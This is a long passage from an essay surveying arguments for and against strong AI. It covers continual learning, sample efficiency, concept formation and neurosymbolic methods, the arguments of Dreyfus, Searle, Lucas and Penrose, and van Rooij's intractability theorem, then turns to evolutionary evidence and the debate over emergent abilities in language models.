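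Engineers already have partial remedies. An agent can save notes and search them later, and Genewein and colleagues observe that some people count this as continual learning, even though the weights do not change. Notes work well for facts such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that nobody can put into words, which the hand-written medical programs of the 1970s also failed to capture well. A full solution would update the weights without damaging what the model can already do. It would still be a component, since it could start from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning after pretraining already makes models somewhat less dependent on other people's records. Self-delusion is less of a problem in newer models, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this trend will continue.

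Silver is attempting something more radical with Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through experience without imitating human data at all. He raised over $1 billion for it in April 2026. Transformer quotes him conceding that generative language, video and code will succeed without him and "are in good hands". His best precedent is AlphaZero, which could play millions of games against itself at no risk. A machine that began without human knowledge would need a comparable source of practice for law or medicine, where feedback can't be sped up and is often unclear. This is a reason to doubt that engineers will discard pretraining soon, even if Silver is right that experience teaches things text cannot.

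### Learning from a few examples

A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving before taking the test, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads, over 100,000 times as many, as well as billions in simulation. The gap is large, but this comparison exaggerates it, because Waymo did not need every one of those miles to become competent and holds its cars to a higher standard than a new driver has to meet.

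François Chollet, an AI researcher, based a definition of intelligence on this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that with enough data, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Each of his ARC puzzles shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet's company, Ndea, combines neural networks with a search for short programs, using the network to suggest which programs to try first. If a program of a few lines reproduces three examples exactly, it has probably captured the rule.

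Hoffmann's scaling formula suggests why size alone would not close the gap. A larger network reaches a given error with somewhat less text, but the part of the error due to limited text still shrinks at the same slow rate as text is added. Halving that part takes about 12 times as much text under the published constants and nearly seven times under the corrected ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, concludes that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

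A defender of present methods can answer that people do not start from nothing either. The teenager has spent 16 years seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped for it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. On this view, pretraining is the machine's substitute for evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison is with how a model learns after pretraining, when it can often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever accepted that evolution might explain why people learn vision and movement quickly, but not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, since these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever's argument seems stronger, but it is not decisive, because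 people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

Inefficient learning is an odd candidate for a barrier, because efficiency is a matter of degree. A machine that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can still learn anything for which someone can supply them. It would be stuck where those examples do not exist, as with a new disease or an unprecedented war.

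### Forming new concepts

The most ambitious proposal is that models trained on human writing cannot form concepts that people have not already formed. Alexander Lerchner calls this the abstraction barrier. *From AGI to ASI*, which he wrote with Genewein and others, illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. According to the paper, such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models did not have to discover the concept of force, because it was in their training text.

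Lerchner's underlying philosophical argument is that computation manipulates symbols that some experiencing being must first connect to the physical world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces this idea back to Searle and others, and treats it as a thesis about consciousness. Applying it to concepts requires the further premise that only a conscious being can find a new and useful way of dividing up the world. A rival account requires no such being. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) explains that information theorists judge an abstraction by whether it shortens the joint description of many observations, as the concept of force does for tides, cannonballs and planets. If that is all a new concept has to do, a machine that compresses well enough could find one.

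The thought experiment is less telling than it seems, because no person in 1600 could have reached general relativity by reading either. It took three centuries of work with telescopes, pendulums and electrical experiments, and the authors recognise this when they call concept discovery a society-wide effort. They therefore suggest that a machine may have to learn from raw measurements and test its concepts against the world, which would limit its progress to the speed of experiments. They place the barrier between AGI and superintelligence. Most people never form a concept that is new to humanity, so a machine could match the median person without crossing it.

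Researchers can now run small versions of the experiment. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, from 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931. The programmer Simon Willison lists some of its makers' questions, including Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Either result would be hard to interpret. A model might fail because old text is scarce, and talkie was trained on only about a hundredth as much text as large models. A model that succeeded could have read Einstein's decisive idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, which he had in 1907 and published soon afterwards.

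*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a paper by another DeepMind researcher, centres on that idea. It distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out the consequences of a rule, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Abduction proposes something new that would explain a surprising result. Zahavy concedes that a modern model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's premises, but denies that it could have come up with them.

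Zahavy's main reason is that nothing in the data would have led a model toward general relativity. Physicists had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory had one known failure, a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet is a far simpler repair than replacing the theory of space and time. Einstein instead imagined what an observer would feel inside an accelerating box in space, and realised that it would feel the same as standing in a gravitational field. Zahavy therefore proposes giving models a simulated world in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

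Several replies accept that the step matters but deny that it requires a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900 because classical theory predicted that a hot object would radiate infinite energy. He found the problem in the mathematics and needed no imagined sensations. They also report an objection from a critic, Zheng-Xin, that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory, largely by deduction. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) adds that if the claim is only that scientific concepts originally came from people with bodies, language models already benefit from training on what those people wrote.

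Balani and Panda still think something is missing. They argue that Planck could not accept an infinite prediction, whereas a model with fixed weights faces no penalty for keeping a false rule. They cite tests in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the spread of their answers, a measure of uncertainty, hardly changed. But training does penalize errors, by changing the weights that produced them. A model that kept learning would face that pressure again, so this gap may largely be the same one that concerns Sutton and Silver.

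There is little direct evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can recognise a scientific reinterpretation. In one case, the model had to choose between Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's, which kept the aether. Across all the cases, it chose correctly in 87% of trials when the theories had their usual names and in 48% when the experimenters disguised the names, where guessing would give 50%. Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, because its formula is recognisable under any labels. The model seems to have been recalling the history of science. However, the test covered only five cases, two of them invented, and the model had 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

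Zahavy proposes physical simulation only for the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation, so AI's new proofs in mathematics do not refute his proposal. Genewein and colleagues cite several of these proofs in the current version of their paper but still present the abstraction barrier as a hypothesis.

### Explicit symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help with rules that apply to every member of a class. In an early demonstration, he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, because the part of the network that produced the last digit had never been trained to output a 1. A person would see the rule "repeat whatever you are given", which a programmer can write using a variable, a symbol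 that can stand for any input.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the 2025 survey, told Live Science that a network without loops is a circuit, and that a circuit needs an enormous number of parts to represent some concepts even roughly. In Go, for example, stones form a group if they connect to one another through neighbours. That rule takes one sentence to state, but a circuit has to approximate it for groups of every size and shape. Russell thinks gaps in such approximations explain why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. On this view, a larger network has smaller gaps but never acquires the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) offers some recent support. In its tests on arithmetic, geometry and school-level word problems, ten models had not mastered the abstraction and recursion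 that would let them extend a rule reliably to new cases.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed, but allowed that it might be part of the solution. He thought longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, and METR's results suggest he was largely right. His prediction that the new methods would probably not rescue generative AI looks less accurate, given what models have since proved and built.

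The usual remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which joins a neural network to a system that follows explicit rules and is the furthest along of the proposed additions. When a language model writes and runs a program, or submits a proof to Lean, the program or proof checker applies the rules exactly, despite the network's weaknesses. Marcus argued in 2025 that the success of models with such tools vindicated him. Supporters of scaling can reply that the network learned when to use the tools, and that nobody had to write knowledge of the subject into it. Both descriptions fit the same systems, so the dispute is now largely about whether to credit the explicit rules or the network's learning.

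Some researchers want the symbols inside the machine's thinking as well. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net that developers can weave more densely without closing all its holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, is building a system whose network of concepts can change after training. The company says an engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and that it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new concept to find the answer.

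## The view that no engineered machine can be generally intelligent

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus disagree about what current systems lack, but all three think engineers could supply it. Other critics think no new idea would be enough. Some of their arguments apply to every digital computer, while others apply only to hand-written rules or to learning from human examples.

### Skill that nobody can write down

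Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI researchers were trying to write knowledge down as facts and rules. Dreyfus thought that skilled people mostly work without rules. A learner may change gear at the speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine and allows for a hill without thinking about it. Writing this skill down as rules requires exceptions for hills and heavy loads, then further rules for recognising when an exception applies, with no obvious place to stop. Dreyfus argued that everyday intelligence depends on this kind of skill, that nobody can state it as explicit rules, and that a computer can only follow explicit rules. If all three premises are true, no computer can have everyday intelligence.

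Alan Turing had already answered a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by distinguishing rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which a person can know and obey, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not its owner knows them. A neural network's program specifies how to multiply and add numbers and contains nothing about hills or gears, so the network follows explicit rules, but none of them are rules of driving. Dreyfus showed at most that nobody can write down the rules of driving.

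Hubert Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day, and Sutton's history of the field supports him. By 1988 he and his brother Stuart had cautiously welcomed neural networks, but they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. If so, networks without these lack something they need, but that doesn't show that no engineered machine could have it. The argument also concerns machines that behave like people, whereas strong AI only has to do a person's intellectual work.

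### Symbols without understanding

Searle later reduced his Chinese room argument to three premises: programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols; minds have contents, since a thought is about something; and handling symbols by formal rules is not enough to give them content. He concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The usual reply is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program would amount to a second mind in the same head, with its own understanding.

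Whether strong AI is possible does not depend on whether the Chinese room understands Chinese, because the thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are perfect. It therefore cannot support the prediction that a machine without understanding is bound to fail somewhere. Searle's conclusion was also limited to programs. He regarded the brain as a machine and accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers could think.

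### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic, and a machine could list those axioms, then the system cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. He showed how to construct, for any such system F, a sentence G that in effect states "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two later books. If a machine could match a mathematician, everything it could prove would be a theorem of some system F. They argued that the mathematician can see that the corresponding sentence G is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the machine does not match the mathematician.

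The problem is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can normally prove that much. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. It is reasonable to claim such knowledge for a short list of familiar axioms, but a system that captured everything a mathematician would ever accept might be too large for anyone to check. Experts can be wrong even about short lists. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. In his second book, Penrose tried to avoid the problem by starting from mathematicians' confidence in their own soundness. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that such confidence leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

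Gödel's theorem also does not limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as Turing pointed out in 1947, and mathematicians make mistakes too. A language model can guess at a proof, submit it to a checker and try again if the proof fails, and it can consider new axioms as people do.

Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not the kind that can be done by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If Penrose were right, engineers would have to build a device that used the same physics.

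### Complex systems and living things

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (August 2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. The parts of a complex system, as they use the term, and the interactions between them keep changing, and its behaviour depends on history and setting, so past observations are never a representative sample of what comes next. They hold that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer. They conclude that no computer can have human intelligence, because a computer can run only mathematical models. One of their main examples is conversation. Speakers can change the subject, start joking or reveal a new purpose at any moment, so no collection of past conversations covers every turn the next one might take.

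OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, even though they too learned from past conversations that did not cover every case. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that these models still fail in ways people do not, but their argument would then depend on how often the models fail rather than on what is mathematically possible.

Their premise about models is plausible if it concerns exact prediction, since nobody can calculate what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But a weather model that cannot forecast rain in Paris a month ahead can still simulate years of realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, a computer might have abilities like a brain's without predicting what any particular brain will do. Engineers on the technology-led path do not have to model a brain at all. Their machine must cope with a complex world,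 but people do this with models of the world that are approximate and out of date. The premise is more useful as a warning about prediction, because a machine complex enough to cope with the world could be as hard to predict as a person.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Their reasoning rests on affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that something presents to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because they depend on what else is available and what someone wants. In their view, general intelligence requires finding new uses like these, but an algorithm can work only within possibilities that someone has already defined. They argue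 that organisms can be generally intelligent because organisms have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own.

However, an algorithm does not need a list of possibilities to find one of them. Nobody can list every useful sentence of English, yet a writer can produce any of them with 26 letters and some punctuation. A robot with a fixed set of movements could press a screwdriver against objects its makers never considered and use its camera to learn what happened. People also have a fixed set of muscles and nerve endings. Roli and his co-authors have a better point about goals, which today's machines mostly get from people. But employees also mostly get their goals from other people, and they still find new ways of achieving them. The paper's conclusion is limited to AI based on algorithms, so it would not apply to an artificial organism that maintained itself.

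Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, worried that because any new fact might affect any of a person's beliefs, a machine that checked all of them after every event would never finish. This is a version of the frame problem. Guerzhoy notes that the general problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any computer as the problem gets larger. He adds that nobody claims people always solve it exactly, so the argument shows only that human-level thought *may* be intractable. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists has tried to prove a stronger claim.

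### A theorem about learning from people

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine with human abilities is possible in principle. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that nobody could feasibly produce such a machine by learning from human behaviour. They infer that human-like AI within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely".

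They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any method of learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, such that

Pr(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

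Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* is the set of those that are human-like in situation *s*. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. This margin can be tiny if it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With situations 1,000 bits long and a margin of 1/n², a program that succeeded 1.0001% of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

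The theorem is that no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰.

The proof uses reduction, in which a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that researchers already know to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a size limit *k* and a supply of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds, given a promise that one does. Either some efficient program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss, however long it runs.

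Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked for every distribution. She could solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples, then repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

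If a perfect short program exists, the method will almost certainly find a short program that beats chance in at least one run, whereas it can't find one if no short program beats chance. A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if a fast solution to that problem is impossible, a fast learning method is too.

### What the theorem assumes

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which proved that a problem of this form is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as it can check a completed sudoku. If a fast method could solve this learning problem, then fast methods that use random choices could solve every problem in NP. The theorem therefore assumes that they cannot, written NP ⊄ BPP. This assumption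 is slightly stronger than the famous P ≠ NP, which says that no fast method *without* random choices can solve them all.

Most specialists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers in June had no viable approach to settling P versus NP.

The theorem still stands after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, because it rests on a weaker assumption. Under that hypothesis, solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's computer-checked disproof, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). These disproofs did not settle P versus NP, because a running time such as 2^√n is less than exponential but still outgrows every fixed power of *n*.

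But it does weaken the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that scaling up to situations of human complexity will necessarily take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone never implied that, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting NP-hard problems to take exponential time. Subexponential time can be far shorter. For *n* = 900, 2^√n is about a billion steps, which a laptop can run quickly, while 2ⁿ has 271 digits. Learning may still be exponentially hard in the worst case, but showing that now requires a separate argument.

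Hirahara's hard cases also depend on a tight length limit K. When a perfect program exists in these cases, it counts the 1s in certain positions and reports whether the total is odd. Hirahara observes that Gaussian elimination, a standard method in algebra, easily finds a rule that fits the examples. The difficult part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. For a string of 10,000 bits, listing the positions to count takes about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. Once K allows for that, these cases are no longer hard, and the largest neural networks are far bigger, with many billions of adjustable numbers. Other proofs, based on assumptions from cryptography, show that some rules are hard to learn even without a tight length limit, but the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not rely on those proofs.

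### Whether human behaviour is one of the hard cases

Within weeks of the paper's publication, Guerzhoy (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*: the paper uses the letter D for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The four steps above need a method that works on every such distribution, since the Perfect-vs-Chance examples have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour but failed on those examples could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction.

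Guerzhoy supports this by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. No step of the proof changes, so it would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Photographs are learnable because they have structure. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to look alike, and objects consist of smaller parts. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to such patterns. Human behaviour is also highly structured. Someone learning to predict human chess moves, for example, can ignore every illegal one. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known roughly this since the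 1980s, and that the result does not show that human behaviour is such a distribution.

One way to repair the proof is to argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that produce codes nobody can break, so a complete record of what they do would include some unlearnable results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that including the written steps in the data would make the learning much easier. If the data left out the steps and a secret key, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the coded message. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that a machine can learn human behaviour.

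van Rooij and colleagues also use the theorem against combining narrow systems. If engineers could feasibly build each part of human cognition and then put the parts together, they would have a feasible way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out. It follows that either some of the parts or the assembly must be intractable. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the same unproved step from arbitrary distributions to human behaviour. Without that step, the theorem gives no reason to think that a patchwork of narrow systems could not become general.

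The authors say that today's impressive systems are "decoys" whose likeness to people disappears under careful testing. That may be true, but strong AI does not have to resemble people. A machine that finds a correct proof by a route no mathematician would take has still done the mathematician's job. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) raises the objection that complexity theory mainly describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger without limit, while every real mind or machine is finite. Nobody can calculate from the theorem how much computation it would take to learn behaviour in situations of the size that people face.

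The theorem does matter for claims that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls success certain needs a method that provably works in a reasonable time, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved this of any method.

### The brain as an existence proof

None of these arguments rules out every machine. Landgrebe and Smith's is the broadest, covering any program on any computer, but it does not rule out other kinds of device. Roli and colleagues' argument also covers all algorithms. Lucas and Penrose's covers every machine equivalent to a computer program, while Searle's covers all programs but concerns only understanding. Dreyfus's original argument applied to explicit rules, and van Rooij and colleagues' theorem applies to learning human-like behaviour from examples.

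Two recent papers with sweeping titles also concern only particular methods. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that present neural networks cannot become generally intelligent at any size, and outlines what a better design would need. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists 23 constraints on general intelligence and concludes that neither scaling alone nor any single advance in design can meet them all. This leaves open whether several advances together could.

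In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers observed that Penrose and Dreyfus both accept that the brain is some kind of mechanism, even if it does not work like a conventional program. If so, their arguments give no reason why people could not build an artificial mechanism of the same kind.

His positive argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation which behaves as the brain does would count as AI. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless something intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build it. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul guides behaviour can reject the first premise. Someone who believes only that consciousness is immaterial can still accept the argument about performance, if physical processes in the brain are enough to explain what people do.

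This is a strong case that strong AI is possible in principle, but it does not show that engineers can work out how to build it without copying a brain.

### What evolution found

Chalmers's second argument, which is closer to the technology-led path, is that evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too. People can plan ahead, borrow ideas from anywhere and select directly for intelligence, whereas evolution selected for whatever helped animals survive and reproduce. The argument gives some reason to think that engineers could succeed, though they may lack the time or computation that evolution had.

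Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against people who think both that human language is a physical process and that no physical process could feasibly produce beings capable of language. They must either give up P ≠ NP or believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. But a critic has a reason to accept the unlikely event, because anyone who wonders about the evolution of intelligence will live on a planet where it happened, however rare it is.

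Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose a universe has a trillion suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, there will be about a billion civilisations. If it evolves on one in a trillion, there will be about one. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

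The conclusion depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. All observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it evolves easily or hardly ever, so on this assumption its evolution here is no evidence either way. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, if the civilisations are of similar size, this favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a billion to one, which cancels the selection effect. Many philosophers distrust the second assumption because it would let people become almost certain that the universe is crowded without any evidence from astronomy.

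Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on the second assumption. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses and crows have since separately evolved good memories and an ability to solve problems. People would exist to ask the question even if octopuses and crows were stupid, so the selection effect does not explain these animals' intelligence. Their intelligence suggests that evolution can produce a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

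The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Suppose the path to intelligence included several steps so improbable that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would on average be evenly spaced. With four such steps and a habitable period of five billion years, the average gap would be a billion years. Animals have had nervous systems for only about 600 million years, which leaves little room for a long series of very improbable steps in the evolution of brains. Some improbable steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, may have come much earlier, but engineers do not have to repeat those.

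Neither kind of evidence covers the final stage, from clever animals to people who can use language and do science, which happened only once on Earth. The timing of this stage does not rule out that it was extremely improbable, because observers would appear soon after the last improbable step whenever it took place. If it was that improbable, evolution's success is little evidence of how hard engineers will find the same step. Engineers would still have an advantage over evolution because they can study finished examples.

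## Whether new abilities arrive gradually or suddenly

How abilities arrive matters for both questions about strong AI. If they grow gradually, developers should see general intelligence approaching several models in advance. If they jump, a company could enlarge a system that has obvious gaps and find far fewer gaps in the new version. The present model's abilities would then be a poor guide to the next one's.

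### Jumps in the early models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an emergent ability. Scores on such an ability stay at the level of chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers only once they had 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while the largest did much better.

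An ability that doesn't improve as models grow may still appear at a larger size. The Word in Context test, for example, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a significant change in design.

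The size at which a model gains an ability can depend on the model's design. Wei and colleagues report that, in one experiment, training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, another team got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

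| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily, but the score rises from almost zero to 82%. A short test makes the change look even sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will more often than not score zero on 50 questions. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

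They tested the explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, the familiar jump appeared. When they counted how many digits needed correcting in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that checks only whether the correct option received the highest probability. They also created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

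Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as models grew, they gave the right answers more probability, even while the scores were still flat. But the researchers could not predict from this at what size the scores would rise.

An all-or-nothing score is also sometimes appropriate. A customer who needs a working 20-line program may have no use for one with two broken lines. The same multiplication applies to combinations of skills, as *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. If a job needs five independent skills and a machine manages each half the time, it will complete the job about 3% of the time. If it manages each skill 90% of the time, it will complete the job about 59% of the time. A machine could therefore go from nearly useless to fairly dependable at the job while its component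 skills improved smoothly. An observer could foresee this by measuring each skill, but not by counting only finished jobs.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps remain even under smoother scores, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found them with this measure on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

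Schaeffer's team removed some jumps by using the Brier score, a continuous measure that adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the true values (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier error of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% has an error of 0.75, half as large, though both models are guessing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that abilities appear when pretraining error falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous scores.

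A few jumps in ability follow from the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval puzzle that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a clear counterexample to the view that every jump is an artefact of scoring, though researchers designed the puzzle for the purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes whether emergent abilities appear suddenly as contested.

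### Small jumps in a smooth curve

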